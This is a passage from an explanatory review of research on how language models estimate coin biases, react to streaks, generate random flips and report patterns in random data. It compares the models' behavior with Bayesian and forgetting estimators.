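To see how a model revises its estimate within one sequence, Gupta and colleagues compared its forecasts with those of an estimator that gradually forgets. The estimator keeps a count α for heads and a count β for tails, and gives heads the probability α/(α + β). Before adding each new flip, it multiplies both counts by a forgetting factor γ between 0 and 1:

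α ← γα + 1 if the flip is heads, or γα if it is tails

β ← γβ + 1 if the flip is tails, or γβ if it is heads

With γ = 1 and both counts starting at 1, this is the add-one rule. With a smaller γ, the latest flip has weight 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) in a long record, which is a rough measure of how many flips the estimator remembers. The researchers chose the γ that best matched each model's forecasts:

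| Model | γ, base version | Memory in flips | γ, chat version | Memory in flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.33 | 1.5 | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |

Two of the three chat versions discounted earlier flips faster than their base versions did, while Mistral's chat version discounted them least of all the models in the table.

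A short memory would make a model much worse at estimating an ordinary coin's bias. At γ = 0.88, its estimate for a fair coin would typically be off by 13 percentage points no matter how many flips the model had seen, while the share of heads in 100 flips would typically be off by 5. At γ = 0.5, close to the value for the chat version of Llama, the estimate would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Three or four heads in a row would then bring the predicted chance of heads close to 1.

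But the coin in this test came up heads with probability 0.75 for the first 50 flips and 0.25 for the last 50. Forgetting older flips helps with such a sequence, because an estimator that gives every flip equal weight ends up near 0.50.

Forgetting affects the squared error in two ways. Random variation in the few flips that the estimator remembers adds an average of 0.1875(1 − γ)/(1 + γ) at each flip, where 0.1875 is 0.75 × 0.25. The estimator's slow adjustment after the switch adds 0.25/(1 − γ²) in total. Ignoring the first few flips, the sum over the whole sequence is smallest when γ is about 0.89, so Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-2, both at 0.88, forgot at almost the ideal rate for the test. At γ = 0.47, among the lowest values, the squared error is about three times the minimum, roughly as bad as with no forgetting.

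A single fitted γ also can't show whether a model always discounts earlier flips or does so only after signs of a change. An ideal observer who thought the coin might change would keep all the evidence during the first 50 flips, then discard most of it soon after the switch.

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, extended the method to rolls of a six-sided die with one favoured face and to numbers scattered around an average. For Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B, every fitted γ was again below 1, and the chat versions tended to forget faster. Because the sequences also changed halfway (the die's favoured face switched, and the average fell from 2 to −2), the results don't show that the models forget when nothing changes.

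Gupta and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much attention a group of flips received and the quality of the estimate. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that Llama-3.1-8B's forecasts followed the forgetting estimator more closely when attention to past rolls was higher, with a correlation of −0.85 between attention and error. Attention and error may both change as the number of rolls grows, which would produce a correlation even if neither affected the other.

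The Qwen2.5 results come from a coin with a fixed bias, and they suggest a longer memory. If forgetting caused all of the extra log loss that Chlon and colleagues measured, γ would be about 0.95 for the smaller model and 0.97 for the larger, giving memories of roughly 20 and 30 flips. A forgetting estimator with γ = 0.5 would lose 0.44 bits per flip on a fair coin, more than twenty times what either model lost. This comparison involves different models, so the longer memory could be due to the model or to the fixed bias.

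### A forecast or a choice?

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, in *BayesBench*. Each model saw 100 flips of a coin with a bias of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. In the main version, the flips arrived one at a time in a conversation. At each test point, the researchers gave the model the running totals of heads and tails and told it to predict the next flip by answering only A or B. They swapped the meanings of the two letters and averaged the results to cancel any preference for one letter. They took the probability the model assigned to the letter for heads as its estimate of the bias.

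As the flips accumulated, the models' probabilities for the three coins separated in the right order, more clearly in larger models. The smaller models' probabilities often stayed too close to 0.5. The larger models' probabilities often moved towards 0 or 1, although a long record of flips from a coin with a bias of 0.25 or 0.75 never justifies such a forecast. Samanta and colleagues describe the larger models as too confident.

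The larger models may instead have been maximizing, because the prompt asked for a prediction. A probability near 0 or 1 would then be a decision in Wagner and Abend's sense rather than a faulty estimate of the bias.

Results from other large chat models support this reading. Li and colleagues asked models how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses after a record of 64 tosses. For each percentage-point increase in the share of heads in the record, the expected number of heads rose by 0.59 in Qwen3-32B and by 0.97 in Qwen3.8-27B. Both figures would have been above 1 if these models' estimates had overshot as the BayesBench probabilities did. The two studies used different models, so a direct test would ask the same model both questions after the same flips.

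This explanation doesn't cover the smaller models, whose probabilities stayed near the middle. They may not have understood the task well, and how the flips were divided into messages had a large effect on some of them. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's estimates differed from the add-one rule by an average of 26 percentage points with one flip per message, 15 with ten per message, and 18 with all the flips in one message. The prompt included the same running totals in every format, so the model never had to count. Always answering 0.5 would have been off by about 18 points, so with one flip per message the model did worse than if it had ignored the flips.

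### The martingale test

Falck and colleagues tested the models in a way that doesn't require knowing their priors. Their opening example is a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company has a language model generate results for the other 50, then uses the completed table to decide whether to continue the trial. The generated results contain no new information about the drug, so adding them should not change the forecast on average. This requirement is called the martingale property, and every Bayesian predictor of exchangeable data satisfies it.

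Suppose a coin has landed heads seven times in ten flips. The add-one rule gives heads a probability of 8/12, or 0.667. Now let the predictor generate an eleventh flip from its own forecast and add it to the record. Two times in three the flip is heads, and the forecast rises to 9/13, or 0.692. One time in three it is tails, and the forecast falls to 8/13, or 0.615. The average is

2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 26/39 = 0.667

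so the forecast is the same as before on average. A predictor that rose to 0.75 after a generated head and fell to 0.615 after a generated tail would fail the test. Its average forecast would be 0.705, and it would have become more confident in heads on the strength of its own output.

The researchers gave models 20, 50 or 100 flips of coins with biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and told them that the tosses were independent and had the same unknown probability of heads. Each model then continued each record 200 times. The researchers compared the share of heads in the first and second halves of the continuations, which should be equal on average. They also checked for changes in how each flip depended on earlier ones. To see how much variation to expect from chance, they ran a Bayesian predictor through the same procedure.

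Most models passed when the continuations were half as long as the record, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures became more frequent when the continuations were twice as long as the record. The flips were written as 0s and 1s. When the continuations were ten times as long as the record, the open models drifted steadily towards 1. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only chat models in the study, generally did worst. Training a small version of GPT-3 on 10,000 coin sequences improved its results, but it still failed some of the checks.

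Falck and colleagues expected errors to build up in long continuations. If a model has a 1% chance at each step of departing from the correct procedure, the chance of at least one departure is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. After a departure, the model bases its later forecasts partly on its own mistaken output. A model that fails on long continuations therefore can't safely be used to generate missing data, but its first forecast may still have been good.

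Passing the test on short continuations is weaker evidence for Bayesian updating than it seems, because an estimator that gives older flips less weight also passes. If its current estimate is p and it generates heads with probability p, the new flip (1 for heads, 0 for tails) averages p, so including it leaves the expected estimate at p for every value of γ. But this estimator gives different forecasts when the same flips come in a different order, which no Bayesian predictor of independent flips would do. Giving older flips less weight also can't explain the drift towards 1, because it leaves the average forecast unchanged.

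A third check measures uncertainty and can detect forgetting. As the record grows, a Bayesian predictor's uncertainty about the bias shrinks, so the shares of heads in its continuations vary less. If an estimator has a fixed memory, this narrowing stops. The shares narrowed more slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 than in the Bayesian predictor, while Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to matching it. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after small samples. Limited memory would produce slow narrowing like that in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, but other flaws could also cause it.

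### Sequences with a hidden cause

In many real sequences, something unseen affects the chances. For example, someone might have two coins, one landing heads 75% of the time and the other 25%, and occasionally swap which one they flip in secret. This is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state follows a Markov chain and the current state sets the probabilities of what we observe. The best forecast depends on how often the person swaps coins, how biased each coin is, and which one is probably in use now.

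In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested open Qwen and Llama models on sequences from 234 hidden Markov models with up to 64 hidden states and 64 possible observations. Each prompt contained between 4 and 2,048 observations. They compared the language models' accuracy with that of a standard method that was given the true probabilities of the source.

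The language models approached this benchmark when the source was fairly predictable and its current state soon stopped affecting later ones. They usually needed less data than methods designed to learn such sources from scratch. When the source was very random or its states lasted a long time, the models improved slowly or never matched the benchmark. The benchmark method was also less accurate on those sources and took longer to become reliable.

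Accuracy depends only on which outcome the model assigns the highest probability, so the researchers also compared full probability distributions in some cases. The model's distributions also approached the true ones.

The same models could predict some animals' decisions. In one data set, seven mice turned a wheel to report whether an image was on the left or right of a screen, and received a drop of water for a correct answer. With more than 1,000 trials in the prompt, the language model predicted the mice's choices with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a hidden Markov model designed by neuroscientists. The prompt included the image's position and strength, which make the choices much easier to predict because trained mice usually choose the correct side.

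The model did much worse on rats that had no image to guide them. The chances of a reward on the left and right each drifted over time, so the rats had to keep learning which side was better. Adding more trials to the prompt barely improved the model's accuracy, which stayed well below that of a specialized program other researchers had found through a long automated search. Dai and colleagues compare this result with those from their artificial sources that were very random and slow to change.

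The results on mice and predictable sources make a fixed memory of two or eight observations unlikely. A model with such a memory could not keep improving over hundreds of trials, as these models did. Attention can retrieve earlier moments that resemble the current one, however long ago they occurred. So the γ fitted to a switching coin is better understood as describing how a model handled that sequence than as a limit on its memory.

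### Are the updates Bayesian?

Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models broadly follow Bayes' rule and that most of their errors come from poor priors. The evidence supports a weaker version of the first claim, since the forecasts usually move in the right direction and often by a reasonable amount. The second claim fits poorly with their own forgetting factor, γ. It discounts the starting counts that represent the prior along with the flips, so at γ = 0.88 the prior keeps only 8% of its weight after 20 flips and almost none after 100. If the same γ applies to an unchanging coin, a poor prior can't cause the errors that remain after 100 flips.

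A prior without forgetting also doesn't easily explain the pattern of improvement. For a prior centred on 0.7 to still raise the estimate for a 20% coin by 10 points after 100 flips, it would have to carry as much weight as 25 flips. The first three flips could then move the estimate only 11% of the way from 0.7 to their own share of heads, but the models improved clearly after three flips. Forgetting explains both the early improvement and the remaining error, because with a short memory the first few flips move the estimate a lot and later ones don't add up.

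Forgetting old flips can be Bayesian if the coin's bias may change. Human text shifts between topics and speakers, so it is reasonable for a model trained on it to give recent evidence more weight. A memory of eight flips suits a coin whose bias changes about once in a hundred flips, by as much as it did in the experiment. A memory of two flips would suit a coin whose bias changes every few flips, but such frequent changes are hard to justify assuming. Forgetting is also unjustified when the prompt states that all flips are independent and have the same probability, as it did in the martingale test.

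Averaging the Qwen2.5 models' forecasts over different orders of the same 256 flips helps separate their use of the counts from their response to order. When Chlon and colleagues did this, the distance from the Bayesian rule fell from 0.020 to 0.002 bits in the smaller model and from 0.011 to 0.001 bits in the larger. The comparison is approximate because they calculated the averaged figures slightly differently, but it suggests that the models used the counts almost perfectly and that about nine tenths of their small error came from the order of the flips.

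## Do language models expect a streak to continue or to break?

After a fair coin lands heads five times in a row, people can make two opposite mistakes about the next flip. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that tails has become more likely, and the hot hand fallacy is the belief that heads has. The term "hot hand" comes from basketball, where fans think that a player who has just scored is more likely to score again.

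Whether it is a mistake to expect a streak to continue or to break depends on what the observer knows about the source. If the observer doesn't know a coin's bias, five heads in a row are evidence that the coin favours heads, and the add-one rule raises the estimated chance of another head from 0.50 to 0.86. If the observer knows the coin is fair, the chance stays at 0.50 after any streak. Expecting a streak to break makes sense only if the source switches more often than chance.

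### What people expect after a run

In *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, Rao and Hastie (2023) showed people sequences of eight outcomes and asked about the ninth. Some people saw red and blue balls drawn from a bingo cage and put back each time. Others saw the rises and falls of a share price or of an investment analyst's portfolio. When people didn't know how common each outcome was, they mostly expected runs to continue, and each extra repetition raised their average estimate by about 5 percentage points.

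When people knew that the cage held 50 red and 50 blue balls, they instead expected runs to end. Their average estimate that a run would continue was below 50% at every length, and when they had to choose an outcome, only 20 to 30% chose a repeat. A stated rate of 50% had less effect for the analyst and the share price, where people still gave runs of four or more a greater than 50% chance of continuing.

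Rao and Hastie favour an explanation by the economist Matthew Rabin, in which people reason as if outcomes were balls drawn from a small urn and not put back. If the urn holds two red and two blue balls, drawing a red one leaves a 1/3 chance that the next is red, so people who know the rate of red expect a reversal. The same belief makes long runs seem too surprising. Three reds in a row can't come from this urn, so people who don't know the rate conclude too quickly that the source is biased towards red.

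People's predictions also depend on how the question is asked. Bradley (2024), in *Factors Affecting Perceptions of Random Events*, showed 201 people records of 14 fair coin flips and told them how the flips were produced. They followed the gambler's fallacy when they bet on the next flip, but leaned towards the hot hand when they estimated how often heads would come next. Rao and Hastie's participants expected reversals from the fair cage in both formats, though more strongly when choosing. A comparison between people and a model should therefore use the same kind of question for both.

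Expecting streaks from a source they don't know well can cost people money. In *Expectations of clumpy resources influence predictions of sequential events*, Scheibehenne, Wilke and Todd let 238 students bet on either of two slot machines, one random and one with a pattern. When the patterned machine switched symbols 60 or 70% of the time, students could have won at that rate by always betting on it to switch, but they bet on the random machine more often.

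The way streaks are measured can also bias the result. *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2019) found that a classic study of basketball had used a biased method, and that correcting it reversed the study's conclusion that the hot hand was an illusion. The bias appears with as few as three flips of a fair coin. If we calculate the share of heads among flips that follow a head in each possible sequence, then average those shares, we get 5/12, or about 0.42, instead of 0.50. Someone who averaged a model's short sequences this way would seem to find a gambler's fallacy even if the model's flips were perfectly random. Pooling the flips from all the sequences before calculating the share avoids the problem.

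### What forgetting does to a fair coin

A model that gives old flips less weight will expect runs to continue. In the forgetting estimator that Gupta and colleagues fitted to models' forecasts, each new head changes the estimate p to γp + (1 − γ) once the record is long. The gap between the estimate and 1 therefore shrinks by a factor of γ with every head. If the estimate was 0.5 before the run, then after r heads it is

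1 − 0.5γʳ

The table applies this formula to several values of γ. The bottom row gives the add-one rule's estimate when 100 evenly split flips come before the run.

| Estimator | After 2 heads | After 5 heads | After 10 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.47 (chat version of Llama-3.1-8B) | 0.89 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| γ = 0.69 (base version of Mistral-7B) | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| γ = 0.88 (base version of Llama-3.1-8B) | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
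| Add-one rule | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

A hundred flips of a fair coin contain on average about three runs of five or more identical outcomes. At γ = 0.47, the estimator would give a probability close to 1 that each of these runs would continue, and it would be wrong half the time.

These are calculations from fitted values, not measurements of what the models predict after a run. The fitted values also come from tests on a coin whose bias changed halfway, where forgetting earlier flips helps. With γ = 0.97, roughly the value implied by the larger Qwen2.5 model's results on an unchanging coin, five heads in a row would raise the estimate only to 0.57. Forgetting can't produce the gambler's fallacy at any value of γ, because every head raises the estimate.

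### How models write random flips

Models tend to break runs when they write their own coin flips. In the latest version of *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) told six chat models to flip 20 coins. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5.

Eight flips of a fair coin contain 3.5 switches between heads and tails on average. Most of the models made about five, even at high temperatures, so they switched about 70% of the time. People switch about 60% of the time when they try to write random flips. The models also produced too few long runs, and almost never wrote three heads in a row. GPT-3.5 was a partial exception, with some long runs, mostly of tails. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) also found that GPT-3.5 avoided long runs.

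More than 94% of the sequences began with heads, compared with about 80% of those written by people. Llama 3 began 97% of its sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads, which a fair coin does about once in 16 tries. People are more likely to start with heads if the instructions mention heads first. Qwen did the opposite, starting with heads in 47% of sequences when heads came first in the prompt and in 91% when tails came first.

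Raising the temperature made the sequences less rigid but did not make them random, because each flip still depended on earlier ones. If the probability of a repeat is 0.10, a temperature of 1.5 raises it only to 0.19. At that temperature, 80% of Llama 3.1's replies contained too few readable flips to use.

Van Koevering and Kleinberg measured how predictable the sequences were by fitting a regression that predicted the eighth flip from the previous seven. For a fair coin, the best possible mean squared error is 0.25. Sequences written by people are slightly more predictable, with an error just above 0.24. The error was 0.149 for Llama 3 but 0.248 for Llama 3.1, so closely related models can differ greatly.

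Newer models behave similarly. A LessWrong user, japancolorado, told several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to flip a coin and then flip it again. Each gave heads first and tails second. Foster found that late-2026 models often switched when shown their own past choices, and *FLIPS* (2026) reports poor randomness in binary sequences from 237 model instances. The bias on a single flip can depend on the language. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several models gave nearly even results in one language and almost always chose the same side in another.

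### Where the extra switches come from

Van Koevering and Kleinberg tested several explanations for the excess switching, mostly on smaller versions of the models. The task's wording alone did not explain it. They described the same random process in eight ways, including coin flips, a random walk and the assignment of patients to treatment, and every model switched too often with all eight.

The format mattered more. Llama 3 switched on 65% of flips when it separated the letters with spaces, but on only 38% when it wrote them as one unbroken string. With the same coin and number of flips, it went from breaking runs too often to continuing them too often.

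To test whether the models were reciting memorized sequences, the researchers gave them the first four or ten flips of sequences the models had written earlier and told them to continue. The new flips matched the old ones about half the time, the rate expected by chance, and no continuation matched the original exactly. This is good evidence against recitation, although Llama 3's fixed opening is an exception.

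The frequencies of pairs such as heads-tails were similar in the old and new continuations. Van Koevering and Kleinberg conclude that the models copy the statistics of the opening flips, much as an induction head would. But a model that switches too often regardless of the opening would also produce similar pair frequencies both times. Giving the models openings with unusually few switches would distinguish these explanations.

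The researchers also searched samples of training text for strings of ten or more Hs and Ts. They found two such strings in a million documents from the Dolma collection and 13 in 115,000 documents from a statistics forum. Most shorter strings came from computer code, where H usually followed H. So models seem unlikely to have copied flip records directly. But they could still have learned from flips that people made up, because two strings per million documents would still mean about 2,000 in a billion. People also write flips as words or as zeros and ones.

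Finally, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, at each layer of four models to predict the next flip from the model's internal activity. The probes were 61 to 89% accurate and did about as well at the first layer as at the last. When they instead translated the activity directly into output probabilities, accuracy rose clearly above chance only near the end of the network.

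Van Koevering and Kleinberg take this to mean that the models encode the bias early and express it late, but the early result has a simpler explanation. The first layer already contains the current flip, so if a model switches 65% of the time, a probe can be right 65% of the time by predicting the opposite of that flip. The probes therefore don't show that the first layer has computed the next flip.

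### What models predict after a run

The study also recorded the probability of heads after short lists of results, which is closer to a direct test. The prompts told most of the models to flip a fair coin, and Gemma 2 to flip a coin. Averaging the results for runs of heads and runs of tails removes a general preference for either side, and gives these chances that a run continues:

| Model | After 1 flip | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
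|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

GPT-4 almost always broke the run, while the two Llama models tended to continue it. Llama 3.1 also tended to continue alternation. After four alternating flips, it gave another switch an average probability of 0.71. Copying the recent pattern would explain why Llama 3.1 continued both runs and alternation, but a belief that runs continue would not explain the alternation.

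The averages hide large differences between heads and tails. Llama 3 gave heads a probability of 0.74 after four heads but gave tails only 0.45 after four tails. Gemma 2 favoured tails both after four heads and after four tails, so its average near one half doesn't mean it treated the coin as fair.

An informal test in the blog post *When LLMs Flip Coins, Is the Probability 50%?* gave Qwen3.5 4B longer runs from a coin described as fair. The model gave a high probability to another head after a run of heads, and it came to favour tails as a run of tails grew. This looks like the hot hand fallacy, but some doubt that the coin is fair would be reasonable. An observer who starts with a 1% suspicion that the coin has two heads should raise the predicted chance of another head to 0.92 after nine heads in a row.

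*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes a question that asks for the chance of tails on the next toss of an unbiased coin that has just landed heads. Asking for the probability in words doesn't test how a model predicts flips, because the model can give the textbook answer of 0.5 even if its next-token probabilities depend on the last flip.

### Writing flips and reading them

A language model can break streaks when it generates coin flips but predict that they will continue when it is given a list of flips, even though it predicts the next token in both cases. The prompt affects whether the list looks like made-up flips, which tend to switch between heads and tails too often, or like a record of a real coin.

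Suppose a predictor considers two possible sources for a sequence of flips, a writer who switches 70% of the time and a coin whose bias could be anything. If it initially gives the two sources equal probability, it gives another head a probability of 0.80 after four heads. If it initially gives the writer a probability of 99%, the figure after four heads is 0.37. It rises to 0.76 after seven, because a writer who avoids runs would hardly ever produce seven heads in a row. GPT-3.5's figures in the table also fall at first and then rise, but they cover too few flips to show that it makes its predictions this way.

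Inference from data depends on how the model interprets the flips it is given. A model that switches too often between heads and tails when generating flips will produce poor simulated data, but it may still estimate a coin's bias well from a real record. Van Koevering and Kleinberg's results after runs fall between generating flips and inferring from them, because the models were given earlier flips and told to produce the next one.

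Stock forecasts are a clearer case of models reading past results, and in these forecasts they predict that recent results will continue. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024), GPT-4 predicted that past returns would continue and gave the latest ones even more weight than human forecasters did. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) found the same tendency in a language model's forecasts. Stock returns often reverse in the short term, so these forecasts may get the direction wrong. They don't show how a model would predict coin flips, because returns aren't known to be independent and the models may have learned to predict trends from human writing about markets.

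*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found the wavy recency effect, a reaction to rare outcomes, in people but not in language models. The gambler's fallacy may be one cause of this effect in people, so the effect's absence in models is consistent with them simply following recent outcomes.

An experimenter could test the streak calculation directly by giving a model 100 evenly split flips followed by five heads, stating that the flips are independent and come from one coin of unknown bias, and measuring the probability the model assigns to another head. The experimenter would then repeat the test with the five heads at the start of the record. The add-one rule gives 0.52 in both cases, while an estimator with γ = 0.88 gives 0.74 when the heads come last and about 0.5 when they come first.

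## Do language models report patterns in data that have none?

A run of heads may come from a fair coin or from a coin with heads on both sides. Suppose one coin in a hundred is two-headed and the rest are fair, so the odds of having a two-headed coin start at 1 to 99. Each head doubles these odds, because a two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin does so half the time. After n heads in a row, the odds are 2ⁿ to 99. The probability that the coin is two-headed is therefore 39% after six heads, 56% after seven and 91% after ten. An observer with this prior should start to favour the two-headed coin at the seventh head. Someone who is sure the coin is two-headed after three heads, when the probability is only 7%, has seen a pattern too early.

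Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues (2018), in *Subjective randomness as statistical inference*, extend this reasoning to any kind of regularity. They define the randomness of a sequence x as the evidence it gives for a random source over a regular one:

randomness(x) = log P(x | random) − log P(x | regular)

A sequence can be improbable without being regular. A fair coin produces HHHHHHHH and HTHTTHTT with the same probability, 1 in 256. But a two-headed coin always produces HHHHHHHH, while no equally simple source always produces HTHTTHTT.

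Seven heads in a row make a pattern likelier than chance only if the observer had a single pattern in mind. An observer might instead consider ten patterns, of which two repeat one outcome forever, two alternate, and six repeat a block of three flips. If the observer spreads the same 1% suspicion evenly over all ten, a pattern must fit ten flips in a row before it becomes likelier than chance. A run inside a longer record is even weaker evidence, because about a third of all records of 100 fair flips contain a run of seven or more heads. A single tail anywhere in the record also rules out the two-headed coin.

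### A sudden switch to repetition

In 2023, Bigelow and colleagues gave OpenAI's long-outdated GPT-3.5 models lists of coin flips that repeated a short block, and asked whether each list came from a random process or a non-random algorithm. With short lists, the model text-davinci-003 was confident that the process was random. Beyond a certain length, which depended on the pattern, it quickly became just as confident that the process was not random.

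The researchers also gave such lists to a related model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and added up the probability it assigned to six-flip continuations that fit the pattern. Only 3 of the 64 possible continuations fit, so random flips would match the pattern about 5% of the time. The total probability the model gave these three continuations started low and rose to nearly 100% as the list grew.

Bigelow and colleagues interpret the sharp change as a sign that the model selects one hypothesis instead of averaging several. An averaging predictor weights each hypothesis's forecast by how probable that hypothesis is given the record, as the memorizing predictor does with its training sources. A selecting predictor uses only the forecast of the most probable hypothesis. In their example, both predictors start with a 75% probability that the source is a fair coin and a 25% probability that it alternates.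 As the flips alternate, the averaging predictor's probability that the alternation will continue rises from 0.63 to 0.70, 0.79, 0.86 and 0.92. The selecting predictor's probability is still 0.50 after one flip and jumps to 1 after two.

But a sharp change is weak evidence for selection, because averaging can produce one too. If each flip doubles the odds of a regular source, its probability climbs from 10% to 90%, an 81-fold increase in the odds, in only six or seven flips. On a graph that covers a hundred flips, this looks like a jump. In one of the researchers' examples, the change happened between 6 and 18 flips, slowly enough for averaging to produce it. To decide between the two accounts, researchers would need to measure how many flips the change takes.

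Later work also shows how a steady accumulation of evidence can abruptly change a model's behavior. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models how many examples a prompt must contain before a language model adopts a persona. Its formula adds the prior log-odds, the log-odds from the examples, and the effect of any direct change to the model's internal activity. The predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.97.

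Copying is another possible explanation, since an induction head would also continue a repeated block. Bigelow and colleagues tested whether a long repetition would make the model stop doing its task by adding alternating flips to the end of ten multiple-choice questions. On most questions, text-davinci-003 still gave a high probability to an answer letter after hundreds of tokens of flips. Repetition alone therefore did not override the task, but copying could still explain the model's output when the task was to produce flips.

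The pattern was real in all these lists, so the switch was a correct detection. The researchers also tested text-davinci-003 on 20 sequences of truly random flips, and the average probability it gave to "random" levelled off at about 0.6. That seems too low, because a few dozen random flips will break every short repeating pattern, so an observer who considers only such patterns should become almost certain that the source is random. But the question did not specify how complicated a non-random algorithm might be, which leaves some room for doubt.

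### Explaining random numbers

Francis Bacon wrote in 1620 that people tend to suppose more order in the world than they find, and called this one of the "idols of the tribe". In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) tested five language models for this tendency. They used 724 series of five whole numbers, including 81 arithmetic series and 100 series of random numbers from 1 to 99. In the first prompt, they asked the model to explain the regularity in the series in one sentence. They accepted an answer to a random series if it gave a rule that fitted all five numbers or said that the series was random.

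All five models found the rule in every arithmetic series. On the random series, they often gave rules that did not fit the numbers. For example, OpenAI's o3 explained 54, 74, 24, 5, 23 by reversing the digits of each number and then alternately adding and subtracting 29. This turns 54 into 74, but it turns 74 into 18, not 24. o3 and the smaller o4-mini also gave explanations involving atomic numbers, football players, tarot cards and telephone country codes.

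A second prompt added that the model could answer "random" if it found no significant regularity. The table shows the results for the 100 random series under both prompts:

| Model | Acceptable, first prompt | Said "random", first prompt | Acceptable, second prompt | Said "random", second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 52% | 28% | 94% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 43% | 14% | 97% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 17% | 30% | 30% |
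| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 5% | 83% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 0% | 86% | 86% |

The first prompt presupposes a regularity. Anyone asked to explain "the regularity" in a series has good reason to believe that there is one, so the prior probability of a regular source is far above 1%. That belief justifies a long search, but not a rule that doesn't fit the numbers. The presupposition did matter, because most of the false rules from four of the models disappeared when the second prompt allowed "random" as an answer. But Gemini 2.5 Flash still gave an unacceptable answer for 70% of the random series, so the wording of the first prompt can't account for its errors.

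The option to say "random" did little harm on perfectly regular series. All five models still explained every arithmetic series, and their results on the other regular series stayed about the same or improved. But some models began to call nearly regular series random, such as 8, 10, 10, 11, 12, where only the second number departs from a simple count upwards. Under the second prompt, o4-mini called 31% of these nearly arithmetic series random, and Ishikawa and colleagues accepted this answer.

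Judging by the odds, "random" is a poor answer for a nearly arithmetic series. Five random numbers from 1 to 99 would come this close to one of the study's 81 arithmetic series only about once in 12 million tries. Gemini never called a nearly arithmetic series random, so it may simply have been less likely than o4-mini to answer "random", whether or not that was correct.

### What a rule for five numbers is worth

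Many rules can also fit the same five numbers. A polynomial of degree four can pass through any five values, so a rule that fits them all may still be an accident. For the series 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3's rule was that the numbers in odd positions fall by 27 and those in even positions rise by 24, and the researchers counted this as a success.

The rule fits all five numbers, but it takes the first four to set its two starting values and two steps, so it predicts only the last. A random number from 1 to 99 has a 1 in 99 chance of matching that prediction. Someone who tried a hundred such rules on a random series could expect about one to fit.

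At least 28 of o3's 52 acceptable answers said that the series was random, and the rest, at most 24, gave rules that happened to fit. Its 52% score therefore doesn't show that it reached the right conclusion about half of the random series. Longer series would make it easier to tell lucky rules from real ones, because a false rule could fail on each additional number.

The model o3 also graded all the answers, including its own. The researchers first compared its grades with their own on 21 descriptions and found only one disagreement about whether an answer was acceptable, when o3 rejected a rule they had accepted. With so few descriptions, the true error rate could be as high as 20%, and the 12 descriptions of random series covered only two series. Grading errors are still unlikely to explain the main result, because GPT-4.1's rise from 8% to 83% came from plain statements that a series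 was random, which are easy to grade.

Ishikawa and colleagues also conclude that o3 gave false rules even where it recognized them as wrong, because it rejected 48 of its own 100 answers when grading them. But the grading prompt stated how the series had been generated and presented a finished rule to check. The result shows that o3 could find its mistakes in a separate check, not that it had noticed them when it wrote the answers.

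### Is a larger record a false pattern?

People can also see links that don't exist, such as one between belonging to a group and behaving well. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with about 100 people on each of three tasks. In the first, participants read 39 statements about animals from two groups and chose which group they would like a teammate from. The larger group had 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 good and 4 bad, which is the same ratio. People chose the smaller group 46% of the time. The models chose it 15% of the time on average, from 4% for GPT-3.5 to 32% for Qwen2.5-14B.

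In both groups, 69% of the acts were good, so the researchers treat an even split between the groups as neutral and a preference for the larger group as a sign of an illusory pattern. But equal shares don't make the groups equally good choices for an observer who starts with a uniform prior, because the smaller record moves the estimate less far from one half. The add-one rule gives the next act a 19/28 = 0.679 chance of being good in the larger group and a 10/15 = 0.667 chance in the smaller one.

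The difference is tiny, but the participant has to choose one group, and someone who wants the better teammate should choose the larger group every time. A participant who never chooses the smaller group may therefore be maximizing. The second task, a choice between two companies to invest in, has the same problem. The larger company had 16 positive reports and 8 negative ones, and the smaller had 8 and 4, which gives estimates of 0.654 and 0.643. People chose the smaller company 40% of the time, and the models chose it 31% of the time on average.

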